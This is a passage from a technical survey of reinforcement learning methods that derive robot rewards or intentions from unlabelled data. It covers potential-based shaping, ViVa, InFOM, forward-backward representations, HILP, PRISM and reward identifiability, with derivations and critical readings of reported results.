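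A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted total of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total from a given start, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best.

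The proof takes one step. The optimal Q-values satisfy Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the same equation for a task with reward r + F, so the optimal Q-values of that task are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a wrong policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

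According to the slides, the task's optimal value function is a good choice for the potential Φ, because shaping with it gives every state an optimal value of 0, which makes learning easy. An ICVF trained on video is an obvious candidate for Φ, since it approximates how close each state is to the goal.

In the example, using the faulty V as the potential removes the incentive to stay. Each step in the dead end earns 0.99 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.002, for a discounted total of 0.2. Walking earns −8.36 on the first step and 1 on each of the other nine, which also gives a discounted total of 0.2. The goal reward of 0.91 then makes walking the better choice.

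The agent still loses 8.36 when it first leaves, so it may take a long time to discover that leaving is better in the long run. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Experience can therefore correct a wrong potential, just as it can correct wrong initial Q-values. But ViVa's value function is frozen, so any error it adds to the reward remains however much the agent practises.

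The guarantees have conditions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks. Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that when episodes have a limited length, the potential must be 0 in every terminal state. ViVa's value is 0 at the goal but not in a state where the robot runs out of time. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) say that how much shaping speeds up learning depends on the initial Q-values and the task reward.

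### Why ViVa adds the value directly

Dashora and colleagues reproduce the proof for this method in their appendix. When they tried the method in a maze, the only difference they saw was that returns varied more. They thought this could destabilise training, so they kept the simple sum.

The test was easy for the simple sum, though. The value function had trained on the complete maze dataset, including the area around the goal, so its values were probably close to correct. With correct values, both methods favour the same route. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a serious error like the one in the dead end.

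Shaping worked better in later experiments with less reliable signals. Müller and Kudenko had small vision-language models compare pairs of images and trained a scoring network on the answers. They either added the score directly to the sparse reward or used it as a potential for shaping. They tested both methods on two simulated tabletop tasks and three in Franka Kitchen. Adding the score directly interfered with learning on three of the five tasks, while shaping improved on the sparse reward in all five. They also replaced the models' answers with labels of a chosen accuracy, and the robot still learned to open a door when every label was wrong, although it made slower progress at first.

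Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that even a small departure from the formula matters. Someone might leave out γ and simply reward the increase in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as VIP does with its distance. The discounted total is then

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + … ]

The sum in brackets is what an agent would collect if it received the potential as a reward at every step, as in ViVa. Leaving out γ therefore brings back the incentive to stay in states that look good, although at γ = 0.99 it is only a hundredth as strong. When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-preserving shaping from their system, the robot stopped in states that were nearly good enough, and average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%.

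Their completion reward also came from the learned model, which counted a task as finished once it estimated 95% progress. Shaping preserves the best policy for whatever task reward it is added to, so it can't correct a completion reward that is given too early. *SOLE-R1* uses no task reward. It reports a test of potential-based shaping, but the final system uses the model's progress score itself as the reward. In theory, adding exact shaping to a reward of zero would leave every policy equally good, so there would be no single best policy to preserve.

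### Mazes, trays and cupboards

The main experiments compared ViVa with RLPD and three other methods. JSRL (Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning) trains a policy to imitate the recordings, lets it act for a random number of steps, then hands control to the learner. DreamerV2 learns a model of the environment and trains inside it. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard online learner that gets no recordings. The table gives the average return halfway through online training and at the end. Returns aren't success rates, and the columns have different scales.

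| Method | AntMaze, no data near the goal | RoboVerse pick-and-place | Kitchen, hinged cabinet | Kitchen, sliding cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViVa | not run | 8.7, then 16.7 | 30.4, then 47.6 | 62.6, then 75.6 |
| ViVa without Ego4D | 0.89, then 0.90 | 6.4, then 8.4 | 14.9, then 47.2 | 54.8, then 74.6 |
| RLPD | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 21.1, then 41.7 | 54.4, then 72.5 |
| JSRL | 0.95, then 0.98 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 8.7 | 1.7, then 3.1 |
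| DreamerV2 | not run | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 15.1, then 25.3 |
| SAC | 0, then 0 | 0.01, then 0.02 | 0, then 0 | 0.4, then 0.8 |

In AntMaze, the team deleted every recorded walk that came near the goal. The robot's state was again a list of 29 numbers, so this experiment didn't use Ego4D. The value function still assigned sensible values around the goal, and ViVa scored 0.90. RLPD made no progress because its recordings contained no rewarded steps. But JSRL did slightly better than ViVa by imitating walks that had never reached the goal, so reaching it didn't require a value function. Extrapolating is also fairly easy in this maze, since the state includes the robot's coordinates.

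In the harder RoboVerse task, a simulated arm had to pick up an object from a random spot on a table and put it in a tray. The recordings showed about 10,000 grasping attempts, roughly 40% of them successful, along with footage of open, closed and blocked drawers. None showed an object going into the tray or came with rewards for the task. Only ViVa made real progress. JSRL's imitation policy explored the wrong areas, and RLPD had no rewards to learn from.

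Dashora and colleagues also found that ViVa did better on this task than V-PTR's approach of transferring only the encoder. That seems plausible for a sparse reward, because good features can help a robot learn from success once it happens but provide no signal about which way to go before then.

For the two kitchen tasks, the recordings contained only failures, with 1,013 attempts on the hinged cabinet and 630 on the sliding one, each 50 steps long. The team produced them by adding random noise to an expert's actions and removing every attempt that succeeded. These near misses by a competent agent are much more informative than random actions, but producing them required an expert.

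RLPD finished only a few points behind ViVa on both cabinets. Dashora and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the task reward, which made it negative until the robot succeeded and so encouraged the robot to stay near the states where the recordings end. Presumably RLPD treated the end of a recording as the end of the penalties, which gave those states a falsely high value. The failed attempts in this kitchen tended to end close to a cabinet, so the false value happened to lead the robot to move its arm to roughly the right place.

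### What Ego4D contributed

To measure the effect of human video, the team trained value functions for the tray task with and without Ego4D, using different amounts of environment data. This time the environment data included recordings of successful placing, but the robot didn't have them during its online practice. With little environment data, pre-training on Ego4D roughly doubled the return. The benefit shrank as the amount of environment data increased.

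Without environment data, the Ego4D value function performed poorly. Dashora and colleagues attribute this to the large visual difference between the simulator and videos of people cooking or washing cars. In V-PTR, human video without the robot phase was also not enough. ViVa learns about the robot's environment through fine-tuning on environment data, and training on Ego4D reduces how much of that data it needs.

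Even that claim rests on noisy results. In the tray comparison in the table, ViVa ended with a return of 16.7 ± 16.7 with Ego4D and 8.4 ± 14.6 without it, over eight training runs each. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference of 8.3 is about as large as its standard error of 7.8, so it could easily be chance. The spread also suggests that some runs learned the task and others didn't. In the kitchen, Ego4D seemed to speed up learning on the hinged cabinet. The halfway return was twice as high with it, but the halfway figures also vary a lot between runs, and the final returns were almost identical.

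### Values off the training data

The dead end in the example arises only if a state looks much closer to the goal than it is. A robot in training is likely to find such states if they exist, because it keeps visiting new places and moves towards whatever earns more reward. Dashora and colleagues acknowledge that these errors can push the agent into states that only appear close to the goal. They suggest continuing to train the value function during online practice, so that each visit to such a state becomes a counterexample. They didn't test this, and it would make the reward change while the robot was learning from it.

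Tan and colleagues try to detect unfamiliar states instead. Their model makes two estimates of progress, one by comparing the current image with the start of the task and one by comparing it with the goal. The two usually agree in familiar states and tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones. When they diverge, the system mostly ignores the new progress estimate and keeps the previous one. *ProgAgent* (2026) combines potential-based shaping with an adversarial step meant to reduce false positives in states that look familiar but that the agent hasn't explored. The training data for *SOLE-R1* includes deliberately spoiled demonstrations, such as video segments played backwards so that the robot appears to undo its work.

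All of these methods target states that the training data covers badly, but states that look ordinary can also be misleading. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that several learned reward models credited robots with progress for handling the wrong object, even in simple pick-and-place scenes. Like the wrong-drawer failures, these mistakes can look familiar, so a check for unfamiliar images could easily miss them.

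## InFOM: inferring the intentions of unknown data collectors

An ICVF picks frames as goals, so it doesn't matter who made the recordings or why. InFOM (intention-conditioned flow occupancy models), by Zheng and colleagues, instead infers z from the behaviour of whoever produced the data. Suppose ten operators have steered the same robot arm around a kitchen. Where the arm goes next depends on both where it is now and what its operator wants, and a model that leaves out the operator's intention has to average over all ten people.

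Unlike passive data, the operators' log has to include the arm's actions, because InFOM uses them at every stage. InFOM also needs a second dataset with rewards for the final task, so only its pre-training is reward-free.

### An intention from the next step

Pre-training uses two consecutive steps from a log, (s, a) and (s′, a′), where s is a state and a is the action taken in it. An encoder takes s′ and a′ and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over z, a list of 128 or 512 numbers depending on the task. A second network, the occupancy model, takes s, a and a z drawn from that distribution, and predicts which states the arm will visit later. The encoder uses the next step because the occupancy model already has s and a, so a z computed from them would add no information.

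Zheng and colleagues assume that consecutive steps share an intention, because a z from one step can help predict the future of the previous step only if both served the same intention. Taken literally, this assumption means that an operator's intention never changes within a recording. They acknowledge that pairs of steps may not capture the intention behind a whole recording.

The log contains no correct values of z to learn from, so the encoder learns from whether its z improves the prediction. The aim is a high value of log q(s₊ | s, a), the log-probability that the model gives to an outcome s₊ that really followed. Computing it exactly would require averaging over every possible z. Variational inference maximises a lower bound instead:

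log q(s₊ | s, a) ≥ E[ log q(s₊ | s, a, z) ] − KL( e(z | s′, a′) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here e is the encoder's distribution, the expectation is over z drawn from e, and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The bound follows from rewriting the average over N(0, I) as a weighted average over e, since the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound because the left-hand side measures the evidence for the model.

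The first term favours a z that helps prediction. The KL term penalises information in z. Without this penalty, the encoder could copy the next state into z. The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs the standard normal at every step, which makes z pure noise. A single dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8 to the penalty.

The experiments use a penalty weight λ between 0.005 and 0.2, but the bound is guaranteed only for λ ≥ 1. Zheng and colleagues argue that rescaling the states justifies the smaller weights. They also replace the log-probability with a different loss, so the training objective is based on the bound but does not match it exactly.

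### Snapshots of the future

An ICVF gives a number for each outcome, while an occupancy model generates outcomes. They follow the distribution

p(s₊ | s, a, z) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s₊)

These are the ICVF's discounted visits, multiplied by 1 − γ to make them probabilities. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) introduced the kind of model InFOM uses. Each sample is a future state at a random time, on average about 100 steps ahead when γ = 0.99.

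The model produces snapshots by flow matching. It starts with random noise and turns it into a state in ten small steps, with a network v giving the direction and speed of each step. To train v, the program mixes a known target x with noise ε in a random proportion and has v predict x − ε, the straight line from the noise to the target.

The program has no true snapshots for a given z, so it uses temporal-difference learning. With probability 1 − γ, the snapshot shows the current state, and otherwise it shows some state from the next step onwards. The loss has a part for each case:

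(1 − γ) ‖ v(x̃; s, a, z) − (s − ε) ‖² + γ ‖ v(ỹ; s, a, z) − v̄(ỹ; s′, a′, z) ‖²

Here x̃ is a mixture of noise and the current state, and ỹ is a mixture of noise and a snapshot that v̄, a lagging copy of the network, generates from the next step. The same z appears on both sides of the second part, which therefore relies on the shared intention again.

Because a′ is the action the operator took, the model learns what operators with intention z went on to do, not the best way to achieve what they wanted. An ICVF gives extra weight to steps that served the goal, but InFOM's pre-training does not.

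### From sixteen snapshots to a value

Rewards enter in the second stage, fine-tuning. A network learns to predict the reward of any state from the reward-labelled data. For a state, an action and a z, the program then generates N = 16 snapshots and averages their predicted rewards:

Q_z(s, a) = (1 / ((1 − γ)N)) Σ r(s₊)

Dividing the average reward per moment by 1 − γ gives a discounted sum. Suppose the gripper is on the drawer handle, the action is a pull, the reward is 1 whenever the drawer is open, and γ = 0.99. Under one intention, the drawer is open in 12 of the 16 snapshots, so the value is 12/16 × 100 = 75. Under two other intentions, it is open in 6 and 2 of the 16 snapshots, respectively, so the values are 37.5 and 12.5.

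Generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines such values. For each action it takes the highest value among the available policies, here 75, and then picks the action with the largest result. An agent that does this at every step performs at least as well as any of those policies, provided the values are right.

Zheng and colleagues see two problems with taking the maximum. There are infinitely many intentions, so the best of a small sample can be a poor guide. Training a policy on the maximum also means differentiating through all ten steps of the flow, which is unstable. Sampling noise is a further problem, because with 16 snapshots the estimate of 75 has a standard error of about 11. If 32 intentions all had a true value of 50, the highest estimate would typically be around 76.

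InFOM therefore trains a separate network Q(s, a), which doesn't receive z, towards an expectile of the values. With α = 0.9, the estimate v for the pull settles where

0.9 × (75 − v) = 0.1 × [ (v − 37.5) + (v − 12.5) ]

This gives v = 65.9, between the average of 41.7 and the maximum of 75. For the 32 equal intentions, the expectile would be about 61, which is still too high but much closer to 50. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high Q, and an extra term keeps it close to the recorded actions.

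Each Q_z assumes that the agent follows intention z from then on. If none of the modelled behaviours leads to an open drawer, all the values are 0, and no way of combining them will help.

The expectile can also bring back the optimism bias of the ICVF. The encoder's input includes s′, which reflects luck as well as choice. If the drawer sticks at random, z can encode whether it stuck this time, and the expectile then gives more weight to the values of z for which the drawer opened. The KL penalty limits how much information z contains but, unlike the constraint in *Dichotomy of Control*, doesn't distinguish luck from intent.

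### Turning a reward into a vector

InFOM leaves it to training to determine what each z means. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, fix the meaning in advance by letting z stand for a reward function. The purposes of whoever collected the data play no part. Their forward-backward representations use two networks, F and B, whose product approximates the discounted visits to (s, a) by an agent that starts with (s₀, a₀) and then follows the policy for z:

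M_z(s₀, a₀, s, a) ≈ F(s₀, a₀, z)ᵀ B(s, a) ρ(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the share of the data made up of that state and action. The policy for z picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. When someone supplies a reward r, the matching vector is

z_r = E[ r(s, a) B(s, a) ]

with the average taken over the data. As with the ICVF, the visits weighted by their rewards add up to a value, here F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, the Q-value under r of the policy for z. For z = z_r, this is exactly the quantity the policy maximises. The policy therefore always picks the best action according to its own Q-function, which makes it optimal.

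Suppose there are four recorded states and the vectors are two-dimensional. In one state the drawer is open, with r = 1 and B = (1, 0.2). In another the mug is on the floor, with r = −1 and B = (−0.3, 1). The other two have a reward of 0, so z_r = ¼ [ (1, 0.2) − (−0.3, 1) ] = (0.325, −0.2). If F is (5, 1) for a gentle pull and (6, 5) for a hard one, their values are 1.43 and 0.95, so the robot pulls gently.

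This requires no retraining, and according to *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), a few reward samples are enough to estimate z_r. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same representation to control a humanoid's whole body. However, Touati and Ollivier point out that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0.

Training is also circular, because F determines the policy and the policy determines which visits F has to predict. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng and colleagues show that this circularity breaks the usual proof of convergence. In a world with three states, training still hadn't converged to the right answer after 100,000 updates. They remove z from F, so that F predicts only the visits of the recorded behaviour, and use the same kind of formula to turn a reward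 into a vector. This version converged in the three-state world, but its target is easier because it improves on the recorded behaviour only once. It scored 645 to the original's 246 on a four-legged robot, but 11 to the original's 16 in the maze with teleporters.

### Intentions as directions

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, give z a geometric meaning. Their method, HILP, first trains an encoder φ so that the distance between two embeddings matches the number of steps between the states, much as VIP does. Then it trains a policy, this time using recorded actions, on the reward

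r = ⟨ φ(s′) − φ(s), z ⟩

for random vectors z of length 1. The angle brackets are the inner product, which measures how far the step moved in the direction z. The policy thus learns to travel as far as it can in every direction.

To reach a goal g, the robot follows the direction from φ(s) to φ(g). For any other reward, the program finds the z that best reproduces it by linear regression:

z* = E[ δδᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ rδ ], where δ = φ(s′) − φ(s)

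The first factor corrects for features that vary together, which the forward-backward formula doesn't do explicitly. The second has the same form as z_r above.

Directional rewards suit tasks that involve getting somewhere better than tasks that repeat a motion. A spoon that goes once around a pot ends where it started, so the steps cancel and the directional rewards add up to 0 for every z. For tasks other than reaching goals, Park and colleagues had better results with a variant that rewards a state based on where it lies relative to the average state.

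In the original tests on two large-maze datasets, HILP reached the goal in 46% and 49% of attempts, while forward-backward representations never did. When HILP also planned through intermediate states, its success rate rose to 65% and 59%. But the ranking of the two methods varies between tests. When Zheng and colleagues retested them, forward-backward representations reached 25% in the large maze, not far behind HILP, and beat it by 271 to 116 on the cheetah running task. They note that earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks.

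### Where InFOM's gains come from

Zheng and colleagues compared InFOM with eight other methods on 36 tasks where the robot receives its state as numbers and 4 where it receives images. Sixteen of the tasks come from ExORL, a benchmark with three walking or running robots and an arm called Jaco. The other 24 are manipulation tasks from OGBench. For each task, InFOM was trained on 500,000 steps with rewards, plus 5 million unlabelled steps in ExORL or 1 million in OGBench.

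InFOM's main results are a 1.8-fold median improvement in returns and a 36% improvement in success rates. The table compares its average on each group of state-based tasks with those of two rivals. MBPO learns to predict one step ahead and trains a policy on the predicted steps, while the HILP rival infers z from 10,000 reward-labelled steps and then fine-tunes its policy. The first four rows show returns, with a maximum of 1,000, and the others show success rates in per cent.

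| Tasks | InFOM | MBPO | HILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 177 | 259 | 210 |
| Walker | 381 | 309 | 262 |
| Quadruped | 512 | 539 | 527 |
| Jaco arm | 727 | 48 | 30 |
| One cube | 78 | 88 | 30 |
| Two cubes | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 32 | 9 | 2 |
| Button puzzle | 18 | 5 | 0 |

InFOM gained nothing on the quadruped, trailed on the single cube, and had the lowest average of all nine methods on the cheetah. Its cheetah results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 159 around a return of 255 on one task.

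The gain in returns depends on the Jaco arm. On the other three robots, InFOM averages 357 and MBPO 369. The figure of 1.8 appears to compare InFOM's overall average with the median rival's; compared with the best rival's, it would be about 1.6. On the arm, InFOM scored 11 times as much as the best rival. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the arm's sparse reward, and one rival did much better when they gave it a dense reward. Two rivals that also predict the distant future scored below 30, so such prediction alone doesn't explain InFOM's advantage.

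The 36% is a relative gain. Across the 20 state-based manipulation tasks, InFOM succeeded in 34.6% of attempts and the best competing method succeeded in about 26%, a difference of nine percentage points. On the four image-based tasks, the relative gain was 31%.

InFOM still depends on the amount and quality of reward-labelled data. Its success on two manipulation tasks kept rising as the labelled dataset grew from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. When fine-tuning used only steps with rewards in roughly the bottom fifth, InFOM kept just 9% of its performance.

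InFOM did 44% better with the expectile than with ordinary generalised policy improvement over 32 sampled intentions, and had an eighth of the variance, but this comparison covered only two tasks. On the same tasks, InFOM also did much better than a version without intentions.

*Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (Uhrich, Bagatella et al., 2026) repeated the second comparison on ExORL's four robots. Conditioning on intentions helped less there, and the method worked without it. The paper warns that poor inference of z can cancel the benefit. It also replaced the flow with a generator that produces a snapshot in one step, so the policy could learn by differentiating through the generator. This worked better than training a separate Q-network, so part of InFOM may exist only because flows are awkward to differentiate through.

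### Do the clusters match real intentions?

As evidence that z captures the data collectors' intentions, Zheng and colleagues plotted it for a run in which an arm picks up a blue block on the left and puts it down on the right. They used t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a page and keeps neighbours together where possible. InFOM's points formed clear groups for picking and placing, but the groups were mixed when the team used HILP or forward-backward vectors.

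A t-SNE plot is poor evidence of how distinct groups are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that two perfectly separated groups in a plot can come from data with almost no separation, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose the distance between two steps is 1 within a group and 3 between groups. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these to 31.64 and 31.76. Steps are then only slightly closer to their own group than to the other, but t-SNE can draw the same picture.

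Even a wide gap wouldn't show that z represents a purpose. The arm and the block are in different positions during picking and placing, so an encoder that copied the state could produce the same groups. An experiment with discrete intentions makes this explanation more plausible. When the team restricted z to a table of 256 entries, which is more than enough to distinguish picking from placing, average success on two manipulation tasks fell by 78%. The continuous z may have carried finer detail, such as positions, although lookup tables can also be harder to train.

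The plot is also hard to reconcile with InFOM's assumption that consecutive steps share an intention. If the operator intends to have the block on the right, that intention lasts the whole run, and z shouldn't change halfway. If picking and placing are separate intentions, consecutive steps don't always share one.

The encoder's distribution over z depends only on s′ and a′, so two operators who make the same movement from the same position get the same distribution, even if one wants a spoon and the other is checking the runner. No amount of training can remove this limit. InFOM also doesn't recover a reward function for each intention that one could compare with what an operator reported wanting.

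Most of the recordings have no such operators. Exploration programs collected the ExORL data, and a scripted expert with added noise collected the OGBench data. The exception is a set of 73,499 recordings of a real robot that people had instructed to pick up, place and move objects. InFOM beat the best of three rival methods by 34% in a test using these recordings, but both stages used the same recordings, and the test measured success at picking up a can in simulation, not whether z matched the instructions.

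InFOM's performance is better evidence that z is useful than that it is accurate. InFOM predicted future states better than versions with HILP or forward-backward vectors on both tasks where the team measured this, and after fine-tuning it outperformed them on three of four tasks. But fine-tuning normally draws z at random from the standard normal distribution rather than using the inferred intentions. When the team drew z from the encoder instead, performance changed by only 7%. InFOM seems to need z to cover a varied range of futures, which z can do without identifying what any particular operator wanted.

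## Recovering explicit rewards from agents with hidden intentions

InFOM represents intentions as lists of numbers, from which nobody can tell what an operator wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an explicit reward function that explains the recorded behaviour. A robot with such a function could plan for the same goal in a kitchen with a different layout, where copying the recorded movements would fail.

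Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an agent that behaves optimally. Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward r depends only on the state. The matrix M = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ is the table of discounted visits for the observed behaviour π, so Mr lists the value of every state. The behaviour is optimal if, for every other action a,

P_π M r ≥ P_a M r

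in every state, where P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under π and under a. In other words, no other action leads to better places on average.

A reward of 0 everywhere passes this test for any behaviour, as do many other rewards. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and deal with it by choosing the reward that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin.

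Their formulation uses one reward for the whole recording, which is a poor fit for kitchen footage. Someone who fetches a spoon, stirs a pot and then wipes the table has at least three objectives in a few minutes, and a single reward would have to blend them.

### A different reward at every step

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) allows the reward to change from one step to the next. Its method, PRISM, assumes a hidden-intention decision process. The process has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), plus a short list of K reward functions, r₁ to r_K. At each step the agent acts on one of these reward functions, but the recording doesn't show which one.

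PRISM also assumes that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often but not always:

π_k(a|s) = exp Q_k(s, a) / Σ exp Q_k(s, b)

Here Q_k is the Q-function for reward r_k, and the sum runs over all actions b. An agent whose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The program has to find the K rewards and the intention behind each step, and each would be easy to find if it had the other. It therefore alternates between them, a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, reads the recording and gives each intention a weight f_k. The program combines this with how well the intention explains the recorded action:

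w_k = f_k π_k(a|s) / Σ f_j π_j(a|s)

Suppose the network assigns a weight of 0.7 to "carry" and 0.3 to "grasp" at some moment in a robot recording, and the arm then closes its gripper. If that action has a probability of 0.1 under "carry" and 0.6 under "grasp", multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.07 and 0.18. Dividing these by their sum gives the new weights, 0.28 and 0.72.

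Next, the program trains the network towards these weights and estimates each reward afresh, counting the step as 0.72 of a step for "grasp" and 0.28 of one for "carry". Sheng and colleagues prove that the K rewards can be estimated separately at this stage without any approximation. Each estimate inverts the formula for π_k. The logarithm of how much more often the agent takes action a than action b equals Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), and once the program has Q-values it can recover the reward from

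r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, b)

PRISM's memory distinguishes it from earlier methods of this kind. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (also abbreviated HIQL, but unrelated to Park and colleagues' method) lets the next intention depend only on the current one, so it can't represent an agent that gives up after its third failure. SWIRL includes history by treating each sequence of recent states as a separate state, so in a maze with 127 positions, a history of just two steps produces 16,129 states.

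### Frustration, thirst and a gripper

The first test used an artificial agent on a 5 × 5 grid that heads for one corner and sometimes gives up. Every time it hits a barrier, a hidden counter goes up by one, and the chance that it turns back towards the opposite corner is 15% times the count, up to 90%. From 1,024 recordings, PRISM recovered values for the giving-up intention with an error of 5.60, compared with 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for a method with a single reward. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions, but in their table the single-reward method had a lower error for the original goal, at 2.06 compared with 2.40 for PRISM.

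The second dataset came from ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. Water was available at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one reward that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance, and a diffuse one that the team calls exploration. On recordings held out from training, PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 42% for a model with a single reward.

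These scores may overstate PRISM's performance. In the discrete experiments, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the score uses the network's output for the same step, the input already contains the move that the model is supposed to predict, and extra intentions can raise the score even if the agent has only one. In the extreme case, four intentions that each always produce a different one of the mouse's four possible moves would score 100%. PRISM with four intentions scored 56%, short of that extreme, but the scores are still weak evidence for how many intentions the mice had. The match between the recovered rewards and the water port is better evidence, because nobody gave PRISM the location of the water.

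The third dataset was BridgeData V2, a larger edition of the robot demonstrations that V-PTR trained on. PRISM works only with finite lists of states and actions, so the team encoded each camera frame with DINOv2, sorted the results into 2,048 groups, and sorted the arm's movements into another 32. The frame groups are so coarse that a typical demonstration passes through only about eight of them.

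With four intentions, the recordings split into stretches that the team named approach or depart, grasp, carry, and idle. The score kept rising up to six intentions, the most they tried, but beyond four the stretches became too short to name. People therefore chose the number of intentions as well as the names. The team supported the names with example recordings but did not compare the stretches with phases marked by independent observers. The four groups also describe phases of movement more than purposes, since taking a spoon to the sink and taking it back to the drawer both count as carrying.

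PRISM's success on robot data doesn't carry over to Ego4D, because video supplies neither actions nor transition probabilities. The formula for the weights uses the action, and so does the program when it estimates Q-values. The last step, from Q-values to rewards, uses the transition probabilities, which must either be known or estimated from recorded actions.

### Several rewards, one behaviour

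Even with perfect records of every action, a reward may be impossible to pin down. Take the three-state world again, where an agent at S moves to L or R and stays there. Suppose it always goes to L. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out the reward at S because both routes collect it, four of the rewards that make this behaviour optimal are:

| Reward at L | Reward at R | Return from going to L | Return from going to R |
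|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |

The agent may like L, dislike R, or like both but prefer L. In the last row it is indifferent, so every action is optimal, including going to L.

These reward functions all predict the same behaviour until the environment changes. If the way to L is blocked and a new exit, X, opens with a reward of 0, the agent in the first row has no preference, the one in the second goes to X, and the one in the third goes to R. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule gives 1 at L and −1 at R, which sends the agent to X. That is a reasonable guess, but the observed behaviour gives no evidence that the agent dislikes R as much as it likes L.

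The constant reward in the last row is the standard example of the problem, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is misleading, because a constant reward explains the behaviour only if the agent is exactly optimal. A noisily rational agent with a constant reward would go each way half the time, so if it goes to L 90% of the time, the constant reward is ruled out. The strength of the preference can also be calculated from these frequencies. The difference in Q-values, 9(r_L − r_R), equals the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, which is 2.2, so the reward at L is 0.24 higher than at R. Only this difference is determined, so the agent could still like L by 0.24 or dislike R by 0.24.

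This is partial identifiability: behaviour narrows the possible rewards to a set but doesn't single out one of them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the problem in machine learning and in economics, where researchers have long inferred preferences from choices. For noisily rational agents, the whole set has a simple form. Every reward that fits can be written as

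r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where ν can be any function of the state. On a grid with 25 cells and 5 actions, there are 125 rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only 100 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each cell add up to 1. The 25 missing numbers are the values of ν.

The terms with ν are potential-based shaping, with −ν as the potential. Shaping is safe to add to a robot's reward because it never affects behaviour, but for the same reason, we can't detect it from behaviour when recovering a reward.

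Setting ν to 0 gives the reward log π, which is higher for actions the agent takes more often. This reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly but is nearly useless. Suppose the agent in the three-state world moves by pressing a left or a right button, and somebody swaps the wires. An agent that wants to be at L starts pressing the right button, but log π is still higher for pressing the left one, so a robot trained on it ends up at R.

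In the swapped-buttons example, one remedy is to watch the same agent in both versions of the world. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in them. The theorem is about one agent with one reward, whereas video archives contain thousands of kitchens with different people in them, who may want different things.

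### Odd wishes or bad plans

The arguments so far depend on the agent planning well, apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. If someone in a clip always looks for the spoons in the wrong drawer, a method based on noisy rationality will assign a reward to opening that drawer.

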